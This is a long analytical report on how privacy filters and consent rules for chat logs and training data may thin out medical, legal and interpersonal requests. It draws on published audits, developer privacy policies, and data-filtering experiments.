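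A filter that works badly in a language could miss real names, but it could also flag ordinary words as names. The second error would delete conversations at random or nearly so, leaving fewer conversations in that language but about the same mix of topics. Mireshghallah and colleagues studied only English, so we can't tell from their rates which error is more common in other languages.

### A stricter count finds far less

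*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues) analysed 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had turned into public links. Search engines had indexed many of these links, often without the users realising this could happen. The researchers kept only what the users had typed. They used pattern rules to replace obvious identifiers, such as email addresses, with coded placeholders. They then used a language model to identify private details, instructing it to ignore public figures and well-known places.

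By this standard, 8.1% of the conversations contained at least one privacy problem, compared with more than 70% in *Trust No Bot*. Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. For example, a story about Meredith Lexington and a question about Samsung monitors count towards the 70% but shouldn't count towards the 8.1%. The samples also differ, and people presumably shared conversations that they considered harmless. Neither figure is exact, as the language model agreed with expert annotators 77.5% of the time.

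If a developer deletes conversations that contain personal information, the number deleted could depend more on how it defines the term than on anything users do. A filter that flags every name and organisation would discard most of a log like WildChat, while one that distinguishes private details from public ones might discard less than a tenth.

Rates also varied widely by product. The same procedure flagged 7% of the ChatGPT conversations, 10% of the Gemini ones and 37% of the Copilot ones. The Copilot sample has only 2,571 conversations, but that is too many for chance to explain a fivefold difference. People may share conversations for different reasons on each service.

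Of the 9,623 private details that Mollaeefar and colleagues counted, 39% concerned location, the most common category, and 25% were personal details such as names and occupations. Health accounted for 327, or about 3%, and these details appeared in at most one conversation in 300. Because the researchers didn't count how many conversations concerned health, their figures don't show what share of health conversations contain personal information or what share of medical requests a filter would delete.

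In the same study, conversations in which the user typed more than 15,000 characters had privacy problems 2.5 times as often as short ones. This supports the prediction that deletion removes long conversations first, although the increase is smaller than it would be if every sentence carried an equal and independent risk. In the long conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the final quarter of the conversation.

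Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people gradually stop thinking about privacy. People may also begin with general questions and only later ask for something that requires details. Dana might spend 20 minutes asking how guardianship works before she pastes in Kevin's petition. If that is common, a developer could keep a good deal of text by cutting each conversation just before the first private detail. But this would remove the end, where the assistant goes from explaining a topic in general to helping with a particular person's problem.

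### Medical requests

Many medical requests are short and impersonal. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) searched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for people who seemed to want health information for themselves or someone close to them. They used a language model to discard homework, fiction and other unrelated material, then removed duplicates, leaving about 11,000 English conversations. User messages in this collection, HealthChat-11K, average 24 tokens, or a sentence or two. More than half of the conversations are a single question and its answer.

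Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, including describing their own situation. "What is a vasectomy?" is a typical example. The main exception was mental health, where users often began by explaining what was troubling them. They also described their own concerns relatively often in conversations about children's health and heart problems.

A filter would leave most 24-token questions alone, which fits the low rate of names in healthcare conversations in *Trust No Bot*. But the questions may be short partly because both source collections had already been through a privacy filter. Zheng and colleagues had tried to delete every conversation with personal information, so a conversation in which a patient gave a name, a date of birth and two pages of history was probably removed before Paruchuri and colleagues began. HealthChat-11K therefore shows,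 to some extent, what medical requests look like after filtering. Paruchuri and colleagues also point out that users would probably have been less guarded if they hadn't known their conversations would become public.

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied past ChatGPT conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. The donors had typed most of their messages without expecting researchers to read them. About 21% of the 179,057 conversations contained personal health information. By comparison, the conversations in HealthChat-11K make up only about 0.5% of the two million that Paruchuri and colleagues started with.

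The definitions explain part of the difference. Zaman and Hoque counted diets, workout logs and sleep patterns, while Paruchuri and colleagues excluded anything that wasn't in English or didn't look like a genuine search for health information. Still, a developer who used the public collections to estimate demand for health advice would probably underestimate it.

Zaman and Hoque had a language model put each of the health conversations into one category, according to its most serious privacy risk:

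| Main kind of detail | Share of health conversations |
|---|---|
| Age, gender or occupation, as context for a health question | About 40% |
| Diet, exercise, sleep and other habits | About 25% |
| Symptoms | 16% |
| Name of a hospital, clinic or doctor | 9% |
| Stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness or HIV | 8% |
| Direct identifiers, such as a medical record number | 2% |

Only the categories for hospitals, doctors and record numbers, about a tenth of the total, consist of details that a name-and-number filter looks for. The true proportion of health conversations with such details must be higher, because each conversation appears in only one category and the researchers used software to replace names and locations with labels before analysing the text. Even so, people seem to personalise health questions most often by adding an age or a sex, which a doctor would ask for first.

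Whether a filter harms medical requests may therefore depend on how it treats ages. OpenAI's Privacy Filter has a label for dates of birth but none for ages. In one of Zaman and Hoque's examples, which they altered to protect the user, a 28-year-old woman in Mumbai asks a question after testing positive for dengue fever. A filter like OpenAI's might mask the city and would probably keep everything else. A filter that deleted conversations that mention ages would remove her question and a large part of the personal health questions in the log, but would keep general ones like the question about vasectomies.

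The share of conversations containing personal health information also varied by country and gender. It was 33% for Brazilian conversations and 18% for Nigerian ones, and 27% for women's conversations and 18% for men's. The Nigerian figure may be slightly too low, because the model that classified the conversations didn't work in Hausa. If a filter removes health conversations more often than others, it will also remove a larger share of women's conversations than of men's.

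Users also share some medical details only after their first message. Paruchuri and colleagues describe a user who asked how to lower a lab test result and later mentioned that a doctor thought the cause was genetic. Nothing in that exchange identifies anyone, but auditors who read only opening questions would miss such details and find even less about the person in medical requests than the full conversations contain.

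### Interpersonal requests

Of the three kinds, interpersonal requests are the most likely to contain personal information. *Trust No Bot* reports rates of 72% for relationships and 68% for emotions and mental health, well above those for healthcare, job applications or schoolwork. Only topics full of fictional or famous people have higher rates.

Part of the 72% may be fiction that GPT-4 took for the user's own life. The published examples of relationship requests don't contain names. One user asks whether it was wrong to stop texting a girlfriend who had posted a video with another boy, and another asks how to break up with a girl gently. Requests like these would pass a privacy filter, but they are fairly general. A model trained only on them would get little practice with a quarrel that involves four relatives and ten years of history.

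The rate could also be too low. Presidio had already removed some names from WildChat, and the researchers had to abandon one of the most relevant labels, for conversations into which users pasted emails or chat messages, because GPT-4 applied it correctly less than 70% of the time. People who want help with a conflict often paste in what the other person wrote. Such text tends to be long and to contain names, email addresses and signatures, so a filter that deletes whole conversations would be especially likely to remove it. Mireshghallah and colleagues noticed that requests to write messages often included private texts and emails word for word, though mainly about work and money.

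The choice between deletion and masking matters more for interpersonal requests than for the other types. Most of what the filter flags in them is people's names, which numbered labels can replace with little harm. Masking names could keep nearly all of these requests usable, while deleting flagged conversations could remove more than two-thirds of them.

### Legal requests

None of these audits measured how often legal requests contain personal information. *Trust No Bot* had no topic for law. The legal category in *Chatbot Confessions* covered only case numbers, so a long account of an eviction would count under names or locations, or not at all. Hicke and Tomlinson combined law with politics, which puts a request for help with a lease in the same category as an argument about an election.

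The nearest substitute is the category for jobs, visas and other applications, where the detector found a person's name in 41% of conversations and an organisation in 63%. In one example, a student asks for a polite email to an embassy about a delayed visa and gives her own name and an official's, much as people do when they write to a court or a landlord. But the category also includes ordinary job applications, which may make up most of it.

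Some legal questions are as impersonal as general questions about medicine. One user in *Trust No Bot* asked about the minimum age for taking steroids in Estonia. GPT-4 classified this as healthcare, although it is a legal question. Paruchuri and colleagues also found people asking whether particular treatments were legal in different countries.

A filter probably leaves general legal questions unchanged but often removes or alters requests for letters, forms and filings. If so, the deletion rate for law would depend mainly on how many people ask an assistant to draft something. Lawsuits and contracts nearly always involve another named party, a date and a reference number, so the rate for drafting requests could well exceed the 72% for relationships. This is a guess based on what legal documents contain, and no published count of real conversations supports or contradicts it.

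## What developers say they filter and exclude

Companies that run AI assistants describe their filtering in privacy policies, help pages and a few research papers. These documents cover which conversations may be used for training and, roughly, what is done to personal details first, but they rarely mention the topics of those conversations. For example, the companies could count how many of their users' legal requests contain a name or a case number, but they don't publish such figures.

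### InstructGPT filtered its training prompts but apparently not its test prompts

In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI said it filtered prompts to keep its models from learning "potentially sensitive customer details". It probably deleted whole prompts, but one statement, that it filtered all training prompts for personally identifiable information, could also mean that it masked the information and kept the rest of the prompt. It did not say how many prompts this affected.

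That figure would be useful because the datasets were small. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. If 1% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts concerned legal problems, the model trained on about 130 of them. If the filter had already deleted half of the legal prompts, there would have been about 260 without it.

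Readers can't work out from the paper how many prompts were personal, because OpenAI's contractors sorted prompts by task. They classed 45.6% as generating text, 12.4% as open questions, 11.2% as brainstorming and 6.6% as rewriting. Generating text includes both a letter to an estranged brother and an advert for running shoes.

The filter was one of several things that narrowed the pool of prompts. OpenAI took prompts from the Playground, its web page for trying out models, and left out those from products that customers had built on the models. It did this because consent was easier to get in the Playground, where a message told people that OpenAI might train on what they typed. A question about a rash typed into a customer's health app would not have been in the data.

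To train the first version, OpenAI used prompts based on what applicants for access said they wanted to do. One contractor rewrote the applications as vague, high-level tasks, so that nothing in them pointed to a particular applicant, and other contractors then wrote prompts based on those tasks. The rewriting also removed the circumstances that make a request personal.

OpenAI describes the filter as applying only to the training prompts. The test prompts came from different customers and may have included kinds of personal requests that the filter had removed from training, in which case the test did not have all the same gaps as the training data. On the test prompts, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time (±3 percentage points).

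That is only mildly reassuring about personal requests. If 5% of the test prompts contained personal information, and InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on only half of those and 85% of the rest, its overall win rate would drop by less than two points, which is within the margin of error.

Better evidence that filtering may do little harm comes from requests that were rare in training data for other reasons. InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. If instruction-following transfers from English to French, it may also transfer from general questions about guardianship to a letter about a particular guardianship. But the success in other languages was only partial, and a model can follow an instruction to write a letter without getting the content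 right.

### What six companies say about chats

*How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, September 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as products that collect conversations to improve their responses. King, Klyman and colleagues made the most systematic comparison a year earlier, in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. They analysed 28 policies, help pages and similar documents from six US developers, as they stood in May 2025, plus a change that Anthropic announced that August. They concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default.

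The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Its privacy policies didn't mention training on chats, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot saying that Amazon may keep and review interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table lists Amazon's practice as "Not Specified".

The companies differ more in what they say about personal details:

| Developer | Stated treatment of personal details in chats | Can users refuse training? |
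|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Separates and filters identifying information | Yes |
| Anthropic | Filters or obfuscates sensitive data | Yes |
| Microsoft | Removes names, phone numbers, addresses, account and device identifiers, and "sensitive personal data" | Yes |
| Google | No stated removal before training | Unclear |
| Meta | No stated removal before training | No clear route |
| Amazon | No stated removal before training | Not specified |

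The rows for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon describe their policies as of May 2025, which may have changed since. King and colleagues list a clear opt-out for Google in their table but contradict this in their text.

Google, Meta and Amazon may well remove personal details without saying so. King and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but ask where a company would disclose the practice, if not in its privacy policy. Some evidence suggests that personal details remain in chats at least until human reviewers read them. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown.

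### Unlinking a chat from an account leaves the text alone

OpenAI (2025) describes in one sentence what it does to ChatGPT conversations before using them to improve its models: "we disassociate them from user accounts by separating and filtering identifying information". The stated aim is to keep training data from being linked to individuals.

This could describe two different operations. OpenAI could detach the email address on Dana's account from her conversation, which fits the word "separating". The conversation's first line would still read "I'm Dana Whitlock, 43, of 18 Orchard Lane". To remove that, software would have to read the conversation and mask or delete the personal details it finds, which fits the word "filtering". But a company that only detached account details could have written the same sentence.

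OpenAI has a masking tool for the second operation. However, the same document lists that tool among the steps for preparing general training text, between removing duplicates and converting text into tokens, and describes ChatGPT conversations separately. OpenAI probably now runs its own version of Privacy Filter on chats too, though it hasn't said so explicitly.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) says the company uses "a combination of tools and automated processes to filter or obfuscate sensitive data". "Obfuscate" suggests masking or something similar, but "filter" could mean anything from deleting a phone number to deleting the whole conversation.

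None of these current statements explicitly describes dropping a whole conversation because it contains a name, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2022. Microsoft's is the clearest, since it refers to removing information from what users type. If the companies now mostly mask details, the filter should not change the mix of topics. A developer might still discard conversations with too many masks to be useful, and long family disputes would be the first ones discarded.

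Companies also choose which conversations to train on, and their reasons may have nothing to do with privacy. When Anthropic asked users for permission to train on their chats, it said the chats would help future models with "skills like coding, analysis, and reasoning". A developer that selected conversations to improve those skills would leave out most conversations about family quarrels, no matter how well its privacy filter worked.

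### Health information may stay in, or "sensitive" may include it

King and colleagues found that, under the policies they read, developers may train on personal information that people disclose in chats, including health and biometric data. The exclusions they describe depend on who the user is, the type of account or the type of file uploaded, not on whether the conversation is about an illness or a lawsuit.

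Privacy policies show what the companies allow themselves to do, which may be more than they actually do. They tend to be broad because a company gets into trouble for doing something its policy doesn't mention, but rarely for not doing something the policy allows. King and colleagues take a stricter view and assume that a company trains on whatever it hasn't ruled out. Either way, a researcher can't assume that sensitive requests are missing from training data just because they are sensitive.

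The word "sensitive" can cover more than identifying details. Microsoft's list of what it removes begins with names and phone numbers but also includes "sensitive personal data", and Anthropic's statement refers to "sensitive data". King and colleagues summarise the definition of sensitive personal information in California's privacy law, which covers government identifiers, account logins and precise location, but also information about a person's health, sex life, religion or ethnic origin, and the contents of emails and text messages.

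A company that used that definition would remove far more than names. It would remove "multiple sclerosis" from Dana's prompt. It might also remove Kevin's last text message if she had pasted it in for help answering it. Medical and interpersonal requests would lose their substance, while most legal questions would be fairly safe, since evictions and contracts aren't on the list.

If "sensitive" only means passwords and card numbers, filtering it out loses almost nothing useful. A broader definition would have very different consequences for training, so a one-paragraph definition from either company would be more informative than anything else in its policy. King and colleagues found that developers may train on health data, which supports the narrower reading in general, but Microsoft was the only company in their study that acknowledged removing specific kinds of personal data from chats.

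### Opt-outs and incognito chats

Anthropic's help page *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) lists several ways Claude conversations can be excluded from training before they reach the filter. A user can turn off training for the whole account or open an incognito chat, which Anthropic doesn't use to improve Claude even if the account allows training. Under the 2025 terms, deleting a conversation also keeps it out of future training.

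An account-wide setting and an incognito chat affect the mix of topics in the training data differently. For example, if everyone has 100 conversations, 5 of them about something sensitive, and half the users turn off training, the developer loses half of all conversations, but sensitive ones still make up 5% of the rest. If everyone instead leaves training on but uses incognito mode for half of their sensitive conversations, the developer loses only 2.5% of all conversations, but the sensitive share falls by nearly half, to about 2.6%.

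People who turn off training probably differ from those who don't, just as patients who refuse consent differ from those who agree.

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed, reported the conversation as feedback or triggered a safety review. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the change to training on chats unless the user opts out. Sensitive conversations that the old default would have excluded can now enter training unless the user acts to prevent it, and many people with something to hide won't do so.

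Anthropic may train on two kinds of conversation even after a user has turned off training. If the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's ID and may train on it. Someone who rates a bad answer about chemotherapy may therefore contribute the whole conversation. Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its rules. Those models may be trained on more conversations about drugs or violence than Claude is.

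A developer could find out whether excluding users who refuse training skews the mix of topics in its training data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes letting three outside research groups design studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic collected the data with its own analysis tool and gave the groups only aggregate results. With a similar design, researchers could compare how often health, law and relationships come up among users who allow training and users who refuse, without reading anyone's chats. The comparison would also have to include incognito chats, because excluding those is more selective than excluding users who refuse.

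### Business accounts, teenagers and uploaded files

Companies usually exclude their business customers' conversations from training. Anthropic's 2025 terms exclude conversations from Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and its API. OpenAI excludes organisations' conversations unless the organisation opts in. King and colleagues object that this gives paying organisations privacy by default while consumers have to ask for it.

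Excluding employers' accounts from training may also affect what assistants learn about law and medicine. A solicitor drafting a witness statement or a nurse summarising a patient's history is probably using such an account. The training data would then contain relatively more laypeople asking what a witness statement is, and fewer examples of professionals writing one correctly. This exclusion isn't a privacy filter, but it would affect the model in much the same way.

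Age rules also keep some conversations out of training data. Microsoft said it didn't train Copilot on conversations from signed-in users under 18, and Google said it trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to have accounts. Questions that mostly come from teenagers, such as how to tell a parent about a pregnancy, are therefore probably scarce in these companies' data. OpenAI and Meta, by contrast, accept users from 13 and state no comparable exclusion.

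Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, while Google said it may train on them. Anthropic doesn't use raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, though it may use anything the user copies into the chat. So if Dana uploads Kevin's petition to Copilot and asks what she has to answer by June, her question may enter training without the petition. It would then lack context, like a heavily masked prompt, but with no label to show where something was removed.

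The same would apply to medical records that reach Claude through a connected health app, if Anthropic treats the app like Google Drive. More people are likely to share records this way. In January 2026 Anthropic added a separate health-data policy for users in certain US states who link such apps to Claude, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. If a developer kept all conversations in a dedicated health product out of training, the exclusion would be broader. As people moved their medical questions to that product, fewer would remain in the ordinary chats the developer trains on.

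These losses compound those from the filter. If users and account rules exclude 20% of the conversations about relationships, and a filter deletes half of the rest, 40% remain. A developer that only compared its data before and after filtering would measure a 50% loss, when the total loss was 60%.

### Did Anthropic train Claude on its users' chats?

Anthropic's statements about training on user data appear to conflict. In June 2024 it said that it had never trained its generative models on data from users or customers (quoted in Willison 2024). Its August 2025 terms then allowed it to do so. A year later it said again that it hadn't.

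The later statement came out of a dispute over Anthropic's September 2026 announcement that Claude had helped find a new enzyme system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times. Rodríguez Mestre had studied the system for four years without publishing the results and worried that they had ended up in a later model's training data. Anthropic replied that Claude had not been trained on users' input and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden*.

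The simplest way to reconcile the terms with the statement is that the terms allow Anthropic to train on chats if the user agrees, but don't require it to, and the statement describes what it actually does. But by September 2026, Anthropic had been collecting chats under the new terms for about a year, with a five-year storage period meant to support model development. It would be a little odd to ask millions of people for their conversations and then not use them.

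Anthropic may instead have meant something narrower. It could have been referring only to the model that took part in the discovery, which may have finished training before Anthropic added any chats. Or it could have been answering Mestre's complaint, and meant by "users' input" only what his team had typed. If the team worked under commercial terms or had turned off training, Anthropic could truthfully deny using that material while training on other people's chats. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said publicly which it meant.

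Whether Anthropic meant its statement literally matters to anyone trying to detect the effects of filtering from outside. If it did, Claude's training included no users' medical questions, and no privacy filter for chats could have made its answers better or worse. A researcher who found that Claude and ChatGPT handled family disputes differently, and attributed this to their filters, might be comparing a model trained on filtered chats with one trained on no user chats.

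### Why the law treats medical requests differently

European data protection law puts information about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and a few other matters into special categories. A company can't process such data about an identifiable person unless an exception applies, such as that person's explicit consent. Agreeing to a general product-improvement setting may not count as explicit consent. It's also hard to see how Dana could consent for her mother, whose health is the reason for the guardianship case.

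A developer can remove Dana's identity or her diagnosis. If masking makes her unidentifiable, the diagnosis is no longer personal data and the model can learn from it. If the developer doubts that masking is good enough, it has a reason to delete the diagnosis too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception for developing and operating AI that was closer to the second approach. Developers would have to try to keep special-category data out and remove any they found, unless removal took disproportionate effort.

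The United States has no general federal privacy law for consumers. Its main health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds hospitals, doctors, insurers and the contractors who handle data for them. HIPAA applies if Dana's neurologist puts her notes into an assistant that the hospital pays for, but generally not if Dana types the same facts into a consumer chatbot.

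States have filled part of the gap. California lets people limit how companies use their sensitive information but, as King and colleagues point out, doesn't forbid companies from collecting it. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* contains extra disclosures for residents of Washington and of states with similar laws.

The law doesn't give legal problems and family quarrels this special treatment unless they involve something like an illness, a person's sex life or, in Europe, a criminal record. It therefore gives developers the strongest reason to remove medical content, which is the least likely of the three to be caught by a filter that looks for names. If a company filters for names and also removes health information to satisfy regulators, the first step could reduce the number of interpersonal requests and the second the number of medical ones.

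## Experiments that remove whole kinds of text from training data

If a company deletes conversations that contain names or diagnoses, its assistant trains on fewer interpersonal and medical requests, but this doesn't necessarily make it worse at handling them. Researchers have tested whether removing text about a subject makes a model worse at handling that subject, but mostly with filters built for purposes other than privacy, such as keeping out obscenity or hazardous biology. Nearly all of these filters worked on documents used in pretraining, the general training before post-training, and not on users' prompts.

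### What word lists and quality filters remove

Google trained its T5 model on C4, a large collection of English web pages. C4 leaves out every page that contains any word from a list of obscenities and slurs, originally compiled to keep such words out of search suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of the collection with and without this filter and sorted 100,000 of the excluded pages by subject. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine and health, or law and politics. The list includes the word "sex", so the filter could easily remove a page about contraception.

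The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English, according to software that guesses dialect from wording. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of excluded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage and dating.

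A privacy filter that deletes a whole conversation over a single name or number is more likely to remove long conversations than short ones, just as C4's obscenity list was more likely to remove long pages. That list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the words. Based on the published totals, the excluded pages averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 430 for the remaining pages. This matches the earlier calculation for long prompts.

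Other filters try to keep only well-written text. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used those pages to work out who ran each site, and applied ten common filters to another page from the same site. Rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 16% from sites run by counsellors, but 47% from sites about women's fashion. Many of the fashion pages were lists of products. These rules would therefore raise the share of legal and counselling text.

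A filter that gives higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia had a different effect. When Lucy and colleagues used it to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, it removed 16% of pages from sites about insurance and care, and 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma". Whether a filter reduces the share of text about a personal subject evidently depends on details its designers may never have considered. Most of the surviving legal pages are also the wrong kind for this question, since a law firm's description of its services has little in common with a tenant's account of an eviction.

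Neither audit trained models on the filtered and unfiltered pages to see whether they behaved differently.

### Privacy filters that drop whole documents

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes a filter much closer to the privacy filtering of training prompts. The developers gathered 238 million PDF files and obtained usable text from 160 million. They then had another language model read the first page of each file and judge whether it contained personal information that was sensitive in itself or that linked sensitive information to an individual, as a diagnosis attached to a name presumably would.

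The developers found that this worked only if the filter accounted for document type. They used human annotators to work out which types were unsuitable for the public, then wrote rules for which types to remove and which to keep despite the personal information in them. Document type matters because a published court judgment and a scanned hospital letter might both name a patient, but only the judgment was meant for the public to read.

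Rules of this kind can remove almost all of one type of document while leaving its subject well covered. If a rule removed hospital letters, the model could still learn about multiple sclerosis from textbooks and research papers, but it would have fewer examples of how a doctor writes to a particular patient.

*Dolma* (2024) documents an older open collection with a much milder filter. The filter searched web pages for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, masked them on pages with five or fewer, and deleted pages with six or more. It masked details on 0.02% of the web pages and deleted 0.001%. Deleting so few pages can hardly have changed how well the collection covered any subject. But the filter didn't look for people's names, and doing so would have led to far more deletions.

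### Removing one source of text

To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers have to train models with and without the text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For one set of experiments they divided a well-known collection, the Pile, into nine kinds of source and left out one kind at a time. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions. These are some of the changes in score, compared with a model trained on everything:

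| Source removed | Share of the text | Biomedical questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 27% | −4.6% | −4.8% |
| PubMed medical papers | 15% | −5.8% | −1.2% |
| Legal documents | 9% | +0.4% | −0.6% |
| Books | 7% | 0.0% | −2.7% |
| Social text | 1% | +0.1% | +0.4% |

Removing the medical papers hurt biomedical answers the most, but removing general web pages hurt them nearly as much. Longpre and colleagues suggest that removing a specialised source doesn't remove everything about its subject, because web pages and books cover so many topics.

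The small differences in the table may be due to chance, because the researchers trained only one model for each row. Removing the social text, which made up 1% of the collection, raised scores by about 3.5% in two of the seven question categories and lowered them by about the same amount in two others. It's hard to believe that all four changes were real. The tests also had no separate category for law, so the legal row doesn't show whether the model got worse at legal questions. None of the tests involved advice about relationships.

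Detectors found more personal information in books than in any other source, presumably because novels and biographies are full of names. A filter that deleted documents containing names would therefore remove many books, along with much of the fiction in chat logs. Removing books lowered the average score more than removing all the medical papers, even though the papers made up twice as much of the text. A poorly targeted privacy filter could therefore do the most harm outside medicine and law.

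### Removing nearly everything on a subject

The effects are much larger when researchers try to remove a subject completely. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that knew little about the biology behind dangerous pathogens. They listed 6,178 technical terms and dropped every document that contained at least two of them. In a labelled test, this filter caught 98% of the documents they wanted to remove. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training stage and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the filtered and unfiltered text, with the same amount of training for each, so any difference came from the kind of text.

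| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, without seeing the options together | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Physical common sense | 76.4% | 75.7% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 55.8% | 55.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either biology test, so judged by the stricter one, the filtered model had learned nothing useful about the subject. It probably did better on the ordinary multiple-choice test because models can often pick out a likely answer without knowing the facts. The other scores barely changed.

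Scores on general tests barely moved even though the filters were clumsy. A second version used a trained classifier to spare some of the documents that the list had caught in the final stage. It still removed a review of Crohn's disease, an article about combining antibiotics, a news item about oil prices during the pandemic and a programmer's question about protecting code. Some of these losses might worry patients. But slightly worse answers about Crohn's disease would hardly change scores on the general tests, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

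In a later study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. One filter deleted whole documents that a classifier judged to be medical. Another kept the documents and replaced only the medical words and phrases with a marker. This second filter works like privacy masking, except that it removes medical terms and leaves patients' names in place.

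With either method, the largest models scored roughly at chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Removing the medical phrases also made models much worse at answering health questions people commonly type into search engines. A judging model rated their answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and about four times less relevant and coherent. One answer included the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Deleting documents did less harm to these answers.

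In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the largest model trained on data with medical phrases removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole medical documents deleted instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Deleting documents had a smaller effect because it leaves many medical phrases in documents about other topics, and models learn from those phrases. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from occasional French sentences in English pages.

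For the same reason, a privacy filter that deletes conversations is unlikely to remove a subject from the training data entirely. Medical facts, for example, will remain in the conversations it keeps and in the pretraining documents.

These losses, measured against an unfiltered model of the same size, were larger in bigger models. Commercial assistants are much bigger than any model in these experiments, so size alone wouldn't prevent such losses if their developers removed a subject from pretraining.

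Knowledge left out of pretraining also takes a lot of training to restore. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology text, and the models still hadn't caught up with the unfiltered one. Developers can make relearning even harder by actively training a model against the unwanted text. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a one-billion-parameter model trained this way against medical text needed over 20 times as much of it to catch up as a model whose training data had only left it out.

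A model can also make up for missing knowledge if the information is in its context. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Similarly, an assistant that knew little about guardianship in Ohio could use the statute if Dana pasted it in or the assistant found it through a web search.

### Removing conversations from post-training

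User prompts mostly enter training after the model has acquired its knowledge, so experiments at that stage are more relevant to privacy filtering, but there are fewer of them. *Tulu 3* describes experiments that removed four kinds of example conversation, one at a time, from supervised fine-tuning: the chats drawn mainly from WildChat, the safety examples, the maths examples, and a set of synthetic examples written from the viewpoint of invented people.

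Removing the real chats led to small losses, the largest on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges answers to open-ended instructions. That makes sense, because many of the test's tasks resemble what people type into a chatbot. Removing the safety examples lowered the safety score and left most other skills roughly the same. The maths examples substantially improved performance on two maths tests.

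These experiments are the most direct evidence so far that a model gets worse at a kind of request if post-training leaves out examples of it. The effect was clearest for maths and safety, where developers had written or chosen the examples specifically to teach one skill. Real chats cover many subjects, so removing them makes the model slightly worse at many skills.

The test can't isolate the effect of a privacy filter. WildChat's creators had already removed names and other details from the chats, so the test compares filtered chats with no chats. Removing the chats also removed homework, fiction and programming along with everything personal. A closer test, which nobody appears to have published, would remove only the conversations about relationships from the same mixture and have people judge the model's advice on relationships.

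### How much has to go before ability falls

The share of text a filter removes is a poor predictor of how well a model trained on the rest answers questions. Longpre and colleagues filtered pages from C4 by predicted quality. Removing the worst 9% raised the average score on questions by 2.5%, and even removing 54% left it 0.7% higher than with no filter. Filters for toxic text, meaning insults, threats and obscenity, usually lowered the score. Removing 14% of the pages lowered the average by 1.2%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%.

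The share of text on a subject that remains matters more. Performance collapsed when filters removed nearly everything about hazardous biology or medicine, but fell by only about 6% when they removed medical papers and left other medical text. These experiments don't show how much text can be removed before performance seriously declines, and the threshold probably differs between subjects.

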